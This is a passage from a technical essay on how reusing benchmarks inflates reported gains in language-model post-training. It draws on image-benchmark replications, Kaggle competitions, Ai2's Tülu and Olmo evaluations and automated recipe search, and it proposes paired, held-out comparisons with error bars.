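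| Test | Models compared | Gain on original images | Gain on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet and AutoAugment | +9.9 | +18.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet and PNASNet | +26.4 | +28.2 |

Across all models, each extra point on the original test came with 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. The slopes exceed 1 partly because scores on the old tests were closer to the ceiling, and a model at 98 percent has little left to gain. Measured in log odds, the gains on the new tests were 0.87 and 0.91 times those on the old tests for the models in the table, so nearly all the progress still carried over. The models' ranking also barely changed.

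Small differences in how people selected the images could explain the lower scores. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels, which differed in how often paid workers had agreed that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy was 12 points below the original on one version and 2 points above it on another. A lower score on a held-out test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, and comparing models' gains on the two tests gives better evidence. But Recht and colleagues point out that their method would not detect overfitting that inflates every model's score by about the same amount.

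### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, doesn't have to make a new test that resembles the old one, because it splits each test set at random into two parts. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions.

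Thirty-four of these competitions used plain accuracy as the score and had at least 1,000 submissions. In all but one, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. The organisers of the exception confirmed that its public and private test data were not comparable random samples. Among the best 10 percent of submissions, which were the most likely to be overfitted, the gap between public and private accuracy was usually about a point or less. Two more competitions stood out in this group, one with a public test of only 90 examples and the other with data from only seven people.

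Gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the best submissions. Roelofs and colleagues note that their calculation treats submissions as independent, although many probably used the same software libraries. They also note that even tiny gaps are statistically detectable on very large tests. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and a public test of 249,344 examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably.

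Language-model benchmarks are often much closer in size to the exceptions. AIME has 30 problems a year, and IFBench has 300 prompts. By 2024, about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks in the ARC Prize, an abstract-reasoning contest, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 independent systems each solved 30 percent of such tasks on average, the luckiest would solve about 48 percent of a set of 100. Real entries resemble one another, so the distortion would be smaller, but reusing a test of that size still distorts scores more than reusing ImageNet did.

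### GSM1k and newer mathematics tests

The closest equivalent for language models is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 grade-school mathematics problems that annotators wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while many of the strongest models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. This suggests that some models had partly memorised GSM8K, which is a different problem from choosing a recipe by its score.

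Those models are now outdated, but later results are similarly mixed. When Hochlehnert and colleagues rescored reasoning models in 2025, some gains on AIME 2024 carried over to AIME 2025 and others did not. Neither study isolates the effect of repeated selection, because the full record of what the developers tried is unknown.

### Why post-training may fare worse

Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why reuse did so little harm on image benchmarks. Researchers may have behaved roughly as the Ladder requires, by acting only on clear improvements. They also trained similar kinds of model on a fixed training set, so they could have produced few models that fitted the old test images much better than new ones. The evidence does not favour either explanation.

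Both conditions are weaker in post-training. A team hillclimbing on a benchmark may accept changes that raise its score by a few tenths of a point. It can also write new training data for whatever the benchmark measures, which gives it many more ways to fit the test. Developers also read the model's answers and adjust prompts and scoring rules, and each of these steps gives them more information than a single score does.

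The image and Kaggle studies would also miss the largest distortions found in Tülu 3, because they compare a test with new questions of the same kind. If someone wrote new IFEval prompts with the same types of constraint, the model trained on persona data would probably keep most of its advantage, which disappeared only on IFEval-OOD. The ImageNet and Kaggle results therefore support only the conclusion that choosing among models on the same few thousand questions usually does little harm. They provide no evidence that data written for one benchmark improves scores on another.

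### Ai2's held-out benchmarks after Tülu 3

Ai2 kept using held-out benchmarks after Tülu 3 but changed the set with each release. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, LBPP tests Python programming, and RULER and HELMET test how well models handle long texts.

| Release | Held out | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, AGIEval, DeepMind Mathematics, BigCodeBench, IFEval-OOD, HREF | First version |
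| OLMo 2 Instruct | Tülu 3's unseen suite without coding | Coding tasks dropped |
| Olmo 3 base model | MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, LBPP, BigBenchHard, HELMET | BigBenchHard came from Tülu 3's development suite, and RULER served for development |
| Olmo 3 post-training | None marked in the main results | GPQA and AGIEval joined the main suite |

In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) built OLMo 2 Instruct on the Tülu 3 recipe, which came with published lessons from results on the unseen suite. The team's second use of that suite was therefore slightly less independent than the first. Scoring one model per release on the suite still reveals far less about it than scoring every candidate would.

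For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report the main post-training results on a single suite of sixteen benchmarks, including GPQA, AGIEval, BigBenchHard and IFBench, which is probably the successor to IFEval-OOD. They don't separate development benchmarks from held-out ones in these results, and they used their evaluation suite to compare learning rates for SFT and DPO. Changes in GPQA or AGIEval scores between Olmo 3's training stages therefore can't serve as an independent check, as they did for Tülu 3.

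The team probably moved these benchmarks into the main suite because scores were rising. The final Olmo 3.1 Think model scores 96.2 on MATH, which leaves little room to tell good recipes apart, but 57.5 on GPQA. A held-out suite of difficult tests is an obvious source of replacements. But once a benchmark moves into the main suite, it no longer provides an independent check, and the team has to find another to take its place.

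BigBenchHard moved in the opposite direction, from development to held-out use. The Tülu 3 team had used it to choose a post-training recipe, but another team can still hold it out when choosing pretraining data. For Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining and assessed candidate mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. If those assessments included BigBenchHard, its scores could have influenced the base model indirectly.

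Walsh and colleagues also included GSM8K's training split and synthetic mathematics in OLMo 2's midtraining data. Training on such data raises the base model's score before post-training starts, so the same post-training recipe could then show a smaller gain. A suite withheld only from the post-training team can still measure what post-training adds, but the base-model team must also avoid it if the suite is to judge the whole pipeline independently.

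MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Mathematics have stayed held out longest, from Tülu 3 to the Olmo 3 base model. Lambert and colleagues wrote that they suspected Tülu 3 scored lower on DeepMind Mathematics because it tended to write answers in LaTeX. A team that reads this might add training examples with plain-text answers. That could make the model more useful, but DeepMind Mathematics would then have influenced the recipe without anyone scoring a candidate model on it.

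### Benchmarks with dates

New questions can replace ones that developers have already used. AIME provides a new set every year. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

Questions published after a model's training data was collected are unlikely to have contaminated it, provided they really are new and not variants of older ones. A recipe fixed before the questions appeared also can't have been selected using them. Once the questions are public, however, developers can use them to select later recipes and checkpoints. Olmo 3's main suite includes both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and developers can pick a checkpoint by its score on a recent exam as easily as on an older one.

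The version of the test matters too. Ettinger and colleagues evaluate models released in late 2025 on the third version of LiveCodeBench, whose problems date from May 2023 to July 2024. Developers had had more than a year to study those problems by the time these models came out. The score still measures programming skill, but the dates no longer guarantee that the problems are unseen.

Using only the newest problems makes the test smaller. The third version contains 612 problems from fifteen months, about 40 a month. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 2 points on the full set and 4.5 on a three-month window. A new AIME is even smaller and has a standard error of up to 9 points, so a single new exam can show a large loss of transfer but usually can't detect a difference of two or three points.

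Difficulty also varies between problem sets. Scoring the checkpoints before and after a stage on the same new questions controls for overall difficulty, but the stage may still help more with the kinds of problem in one set than in another. This may explain why Olmo 3's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 changed in opposite directions.

### Agents that search for recipes

Some of the newest projects let a language-model agent choose the recipe. In PostTrainBench (Rank et al., 2026), an agent receives a base model and a target benchmark, finds or writes training data, and decides how to train the model. The agent can score its attempts with an evaluation script while it works.

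*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same evaluation protocols for a more organised search. In its system, SRO, an agent first assembles candidate datasets, data-generation methods, mixtures and training settings. In each round, a language model proposes several recipes based on a summary of earlier trials, and a statistical model predicts which is most worth trying. SRO trains a model with that recipe, scores it on the target benchmarks, and adds the result to the history. Each new choice therefore depends on previous recipes and their scores, which fits Blum and Hardt's definition of adaptive analysis.

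The final scores come from benchmarks that the search could query. SRO scores its trials on half the questions in each target benchmark, except for HealthBench-Easy, a set of medical conversations, where it uses 50 of 245. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest search score and evaluates it on the full sets, including the questions already used. Agents in the PostTrainBench comparison choose how many questions to use during the search and pick their final model by its performance on the target benchmark.

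Adding unused questions helps only partly. If luck inflates a checkpoint's score on the first half of the questions by 4 points, and its score on the unused half is fair, the full score is still 2 points too high. Reporting the unused half separately would remove this part of the bias without further training. It would not show whether the training data suits one benchmark in particular, because both halves have the same format and source.

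One search may have reused the whole test. Liu and colleagues plot a search on HumanEval in which the best score rose from 52.4 to 55.5, 62.2, 64.0 and then 64.6, which is also the final score in their main results. HumanEval has 164 problems. With one attempt at each, scores of 55.5 and 64.0 are possible on all 164 but not on half of them, so either the search used the full test or the researchers rescored its trials for the graph. The last improvement amounts to one more solved problem.

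Selection can't explain the largest gains. When GPT-5.4 controlled the search on Qwen3-1.7B with all six target benchmarks, SRO averaged 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the better of the two competing systems and 7.0 for the base model. Much of the improvement over the base model probably came from learning the required output format. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, the base model scored 0, SRO's model scored 93, and Qwen's official post-trained version scored 94, so the ability is common among post-trained models of this size.

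Smaller differences deserve more caution. The average weights the six benchmarks equally, and AIME contributes only 15 problems during the search, so one extra correct AIME answer raises the search average by 1.1 points. On Qwen3-1.7B, using random sampling instead of a language model to propose recipes lowered the final average by 1.3 points, which on its own is not convincing evidence that the model's proposals helped.

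The system also uses the benchmarks to design training data. Liu and colleagues tell the agent to study each benchmark's scoring program, task format and difficulty, and to use examples from outside the evaluation set to decide what the training data should teach. They forbid training on the test questions or transformations of them. The ban should prevent direct copying, but studying the benchmarks this way encourages the same kind of specialised practice as Tülu 3's persona data. A high score then shows that the agent can prepare a model for a known test, which is its assigned task.

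Automated selection can also hide a harmful training stage. In a simpler comparison, Liu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 GSM8K problems, then tried reinforcement learning from the best SFT checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 55.0 to 55.7 at 1.7B and fell from 74.8 to 74.5 at 4B. The procedure kept the better checkpoint, so the final model was the reinforcement-learning checkpoint at 1.7B and the SFT checkpoint at 4B. Because the final score can't fall below the best SFT score under this rule, an estimate of reinforcement learning's effect based only on final models can't show a loss.

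One advantage of automated search over a human team's informal hillclimbing is that the system records every completed recipe with its scores. Researchers could use that record to count the candidates and estimate the selection bias. They could also score the trained models on another benchmark if they kept the weights. Liu and colleagues' main comparisons include only the target benchmarks, so they don't measure the gap. A natural first step for the single-benchmark runs would be to test the GSM8K models on DeepMind Mathematics and the HumanEval models on BigCodeBench.

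## Measuring a stage effect on benchmarks that did not shape it

Anyone who can run a released model can check, without training, how much of a stage effect carries over to other benchmarks. The check needs the checkpoints from before and after the stage and two benchmarks for the same skill. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tested released OLMo 2 1B checkpoints on GSM8K with up to 256 answers per problem. It estimates that the whole study took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, enough for a model of this size to process about 100 million tokens.

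### A study with released checkpoints

Olmo 3 Think 7B would make a good subject. Ai2 released its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, and the main post-training suite leaves out several benchmarks that Ai2 held out for the base model. Ettinger and colleagues state that they did not score Olmo 3 on those benchmarks before release. The study would have five steps.

1. Pair each held-out benchmark with a development benchmark for the same skill: DeepMind Mathematics with MATH, MMLU-Pro with MMLU, and LBPP with HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests.
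2. Write down the questions, prompts, answer-extraction rules, sampling settings, length limit and main comparison, and publish a dated copy before scoring anything.
3. Test the scoring code on models outside the study, and correct it only at this point.
4. Score all three checkpoints once on both benchmarks of each pair, under the same settings. Score one checkpoint a second time as a control.
5. For each stage, report the development gain, the held-out gain, the difference between them and the transfer ratio, all with intervals.

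Instruction following has no ready pair of development and held-out benchmarks. IFBench is in Olmo 3's main evaluation suite, and the model's reinforcement learning data uses constraints from both IFEval and IFTrain.

The control in step 4 shows how much scores change when the model stays the same. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored an unmodified Qwen3 8B model twice on 200 MATH problems. Even with greedy decoding, between 4.5 and 8 percent of the problems switched between right and wrong in three repeats of this comparison. Most of the switches came from how the server batches requests. When requests were sent one at a time, 2 percent of the problems switched.

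A limit on answer length can also create a false stage effect. If training makes a model's answers longer, more of them hit the limit and are marked wrong. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, a fixed limit made the most effective training method look like the most destructive one. Recording the share of cut-off answers at each checkpoint exposes this problem and requires no extra evaluation runs.

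### What each fresh measurement isolates

A reported gain can combine general skill, fit to the benchmark and luck. Each kind of new measurement removes a different part of the gain that comes from fit and luck.

| Fresh measurement | What it removes | What can still inflate the gain |
|---|---|---|
| New answers to the same questions | Luck in sampling answers | Fit to those questions, fit to the benchmark, luck in training |
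| Unused questions from the same benchmark | Also fit to particular questions | Fit to the benchmark's format and source, luck in training |
| A different benchmark for the same skill | Also benchmark-specific gains | Luck in training |
| New training seeds, scored on a different benchmark | Also luck in training | Unequal tuning |

Suppose developers report a DPO gain of 9 points. With new answers to the same questions, the gain falls to 8, so sampling luck would account for about 1 point. On unused questions from the same benchmark it falls to 7, so fit to particular questions would account for about 1 more. On a different benchmark it falls to 4, so about 3 points would be specific to the first benchmark, though this drop also includes any effect of the second benchmark's difficulty or format. Three new training runs then average a gain of 3 on the second benchmark, so training luck would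 account for about 1 point. Each estimate has its own error, so detecting one-point differences requires large tests.

Finding questions that did not influence the recipe is often the hardest part. Developers can set some aside before they start, but outsiders usually have to write new ones, as the GSM1k team did for GSM8K.

Testing new seeds requires more training, but without them a study describes only the released checkpoints, not the recipe. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, so a significant result there can be correct about two particular models without being evidence about their recipes. On HellaSwag, fewer pairs differed significantly than expected by chance.

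Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds. One of their self-training methods lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each problem it gained, depending on the seed, so one run looked beneficial and another harmful. Testing those runs on more questions would not have shown which was typical.

### Standard errors and sample sizes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population. When two checkpoints answer the same questions, he recommends subtracting their scores question by question and calculating the standard error of those differences, so that the question difficulty common to both checkpoints cancels out.

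With one answer per question, scored right or wrong, the standard error of the gain is roughly

√(q / n)

where n is the number of questions and q is the share on which one checkpoint is right and the other wrong. With 20 percent disagreement and 500 questions, this gives 2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give about 3.2 points for models near 50 percent accuracy.

To detect a true gain of δ with 80 percent power, meaning four times in five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about

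n = 7.85 · q / δ²

questions. For a gain of 2 points and 20 percent disagreement, that is about 3,900. Without pairing it would be about 9,800. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for such comparisons, likewise warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

Researchers need to estimate q before they start. Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. A disagreement rate of 20 percent is therefore typical of models that score around 72 percent. Two checkpoints from the same pipeline may disagree less.

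Showing that a gain is smaller on the held-out benchmark takes more questions than showing that there is a gain, because the gains on both benchmarks are measured with error. With 20 percent disagreement on each benchmark, detecting a 2-point difference between the gains requires about 7,800 questions per benchmark, and detecting a 5-point difference requires about 1,300. DeepMind Mathematics is large enough because a program generates its questions, but MATH has only 5,000 test problems. A study of this kind can detect large losses of transfer but will usually miss small ones.

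The transfer ratio needs an interval that allows for error in both gains. Let D be the development gain, H the held-out gain, and SE their standard errors. Fieller's method, a standard way to put an interval on a ratio, keeps every ratio R for which

|H − R · D| ≤ 1.96 · √(SE_H² + R² · SE_D²)

For gains of 8 and 5 points, each with a standard error of 1 point, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.63 and the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.97. Gains of 2 and 1.25 points with the same standard errors have the same ratio, but the interval runs from −0.4 to 32, so only the gains and their difference are worth reporting.

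If a benchmark has too few questions, several answers to each can help. Miller's general formula replaces q with

ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K

where ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the checkpoints, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer from each, and K is the number of answers per question. If q is 0.20 because these three terms are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.08, eight answers per question reduce it to 0.06. The study then needs about 1,200 questions instead of 3,900, but each checkpoint has to write about 9,400 answers. New questions are therefore the better use of compute where they exist.

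Averaging over several answers to each question can make much smaller differences detectable. For HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. He also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised the difference between them from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead of averaging, because a lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

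These formulas assume that the questions are independent and the scoring is reliable. In DROP, many questions share a passage, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. The usual correction treats each passage as one group, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that this still underestimates the standard error when there are few groups. Evaluated sets often have only two to ten sources, and adding problems from the same sources helps little.

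Using a language model as a judge adds another source of error. In the safety and ideology applications in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Some of this error may cancel when the same judge scores both checkpoints, but not if training changed the style of the answers in a way that raises the judge's scores.

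Claims that a stage did no harm need a different test, since a small study can easily miss a real loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which researchers set equivalence bounds in advance, based on the largest change they would ignore. They can claim no meaningful change only if the interval for the effect lies inside those bounds. With bounds of 2 points, 20 percent disagreement and no true change, a study needs about 4,300 questions for an 80 percent chance of supporting the claim. The design also includes known positive cases to confirm that the test can detect a real change.

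Long answers increase the compute that all of this takes. Scoring three checkpoints on 3,900 questions from each of two benchmarks requires 23,400 answers. Ettinger and colleagues report a mean answer length of about 14,600 tokens from reinforcement learning, and at that length a reasoning model would write about 340 million tokens. But evaluation already took 10 to 20 percent of the compute the Olmo 3 team used to develop its 7B recipe. Scoring the checkpoints from three stages on a few more benchmarks would probably add little to that, since recipe development involves scoring many candidates.

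### Equal tuning and nested selection

Held-out scores show how well a finished recipe performs, but not whether a particular component contributed to the result. Testing a component's effect requires comparing two equally tuned versions of the recipe, usually called arms. Both arms should have the same number of trials, equally wide ranges of settings, the same development suite and the same rule for picking a winner. Failed and abandoned runs count as trials.

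Arms with the same number of trials can use different amounts of compute, because a reinforcement learning run can use far more than a finetuning run. Matching trials removes the advantage of a longer search, while matching compute shows which arm makes better use of a compute budget. To match compute in a test of DPO, for example, the arm without DPO could run more supervised finetuning on the preferred answers. The two comparisons can rank the arms differently, so both are worth reporting. Outsiders cannot match an unrecorded search, so they would have to retune both arms themselves.

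Even then, each arm's result comes from one search that may have been lucky. Nested selection repeats the tuning inside each comparison. In every repeat, researchers train a new set of candidates for each arm, choose a winner by development score, and score only the winner on the held-out benchmark. The average difference between the arms' winners estimates the component's effect after tuning, and the variation between repeats shows how much that estimate depends on luck. With ten candidates, two arms and three repeats, the comparison takes 60 training runs, compared with 11 for an ordinary ablation with ten candidates for the full recipe.

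For SFT at 32B, Olmo 3 tested four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This search took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at the paper's price of $2 per GPU-hour. A nested comparison with two arms and three repeats would need six such searches and cost about $440,000 before evaluation. That is about a sixth of the $2.75 million that Olmo 3 estimates for training the whole 32B Think model, and it would cover only four learning rates in one stage.

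Nested selection is more practical with small models, although the result may not hold for large ones. Developers who run only one search can keep the rejected candidates and, after choosing the winner, score every candidate on a held-out benchmark. If the winner leads the average candidate by 2 points on the development suite but by only half a point on the held-out benchmark, 1.5 points of its lead did not carry over. This takes no extra training, but it cannot show how much the result of another search would differ.

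### Objections to held-out comparisons

A model may gain less on a held-out benchmark because that benchmark is harder. Dropping pairs on which any checkpoint scores near chance or the maximum removes the worst cases, and reporting changes in log odds allows for different starting points. Researchers can also run the same pair on several open pipelines. If every pipeline has a transfer ratio near 0.3, the pair itself may be the cause. But many developers tune on MATH, so a low ratio everywhere could also mean that they all overfitted to it, and the scores alone can't fully separate these explanations.

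Answer format causes a similar problem. Lambert and colleagues tried two reasonable prompts for GPQA. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 4.7 points higher with their own prompt than with the other, while Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 5.8 points lower. Some of this is probably noise, but the changes are as large as many stage effects. Researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on the prompt by scoring every checkpoint in two formats chosen beforehand. They can also read a sample of the answers marked wrong, without knowing which checkpoint produced them, and report how many were correct but in an unexpected form.

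A low transfer ratio may also mean that the two tests measure different skills. For the base model, Ettinger and colleagues used about 23,000 scores from 70 outside models to group benchmarks that ranked those models similarly. The same method can check a proposed pair, but it is lenient because strong models beat weak ones on almost any two tests. A stricter check is whether gains on the two tests rise and fall together across many pairs of checkpoints. Some evidence supports pairing MATH with DeepMind Mathematics, since removing Tülu 3's mathematics data lowered scores on both by similar amounts. Using two or three held-out benchmarks for each skill also makes the result less dependent on any one pairing.

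Outsiders cannot verify which benchmarks a team looked at, and no remedy fully solves this. Walsh and colleagues urge developers to state which tasks they monitor. This helps, but readers still have to trust the developers' account.

The best substitute is a benchmark published after the checkpoint. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) introduced How2Bench, a set of 7,000 how-to tasks drawn from web pages on 14 topics, after the release of Olmo 3. A language-model judge checks whether a model's instructions contain an error that would prevent someone from reaching the goal, and it agreed with human annotators 80.5 percent of the time. The benchmark is large enough to detect small gains. It is not fully independent of the Olmo 3 team, because three of its four authors also worked on that model. The source pages may also be in the pretraining data, but when Chang and colleagues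 deliberately contaminated the training data of a 7B model, its score rose by only 3 points. How2Bench has no close counterpart in Olmo 3's development suite, so it can be used to test whether a stage helped with a new task but not to calculate a transfer ratio.

Safety has no agreed held-out suite, and new prompts alone would not make one. Lambert and colleagues judged refusals across their safety tests with one classifier, WildGuard, whose project also supplied some of the SFT data. A model that had learned to refuse in a style WildGuard recognises could score well even on new prompts. A better test would use types of attack missing from the development suite, include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and have a different classifier and human readers check the answers. It would also need enough prompts. One of the false findings Xu and colleagues describe, a 10-point fall in refusals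 after self-training, came from a safety test that was too small.
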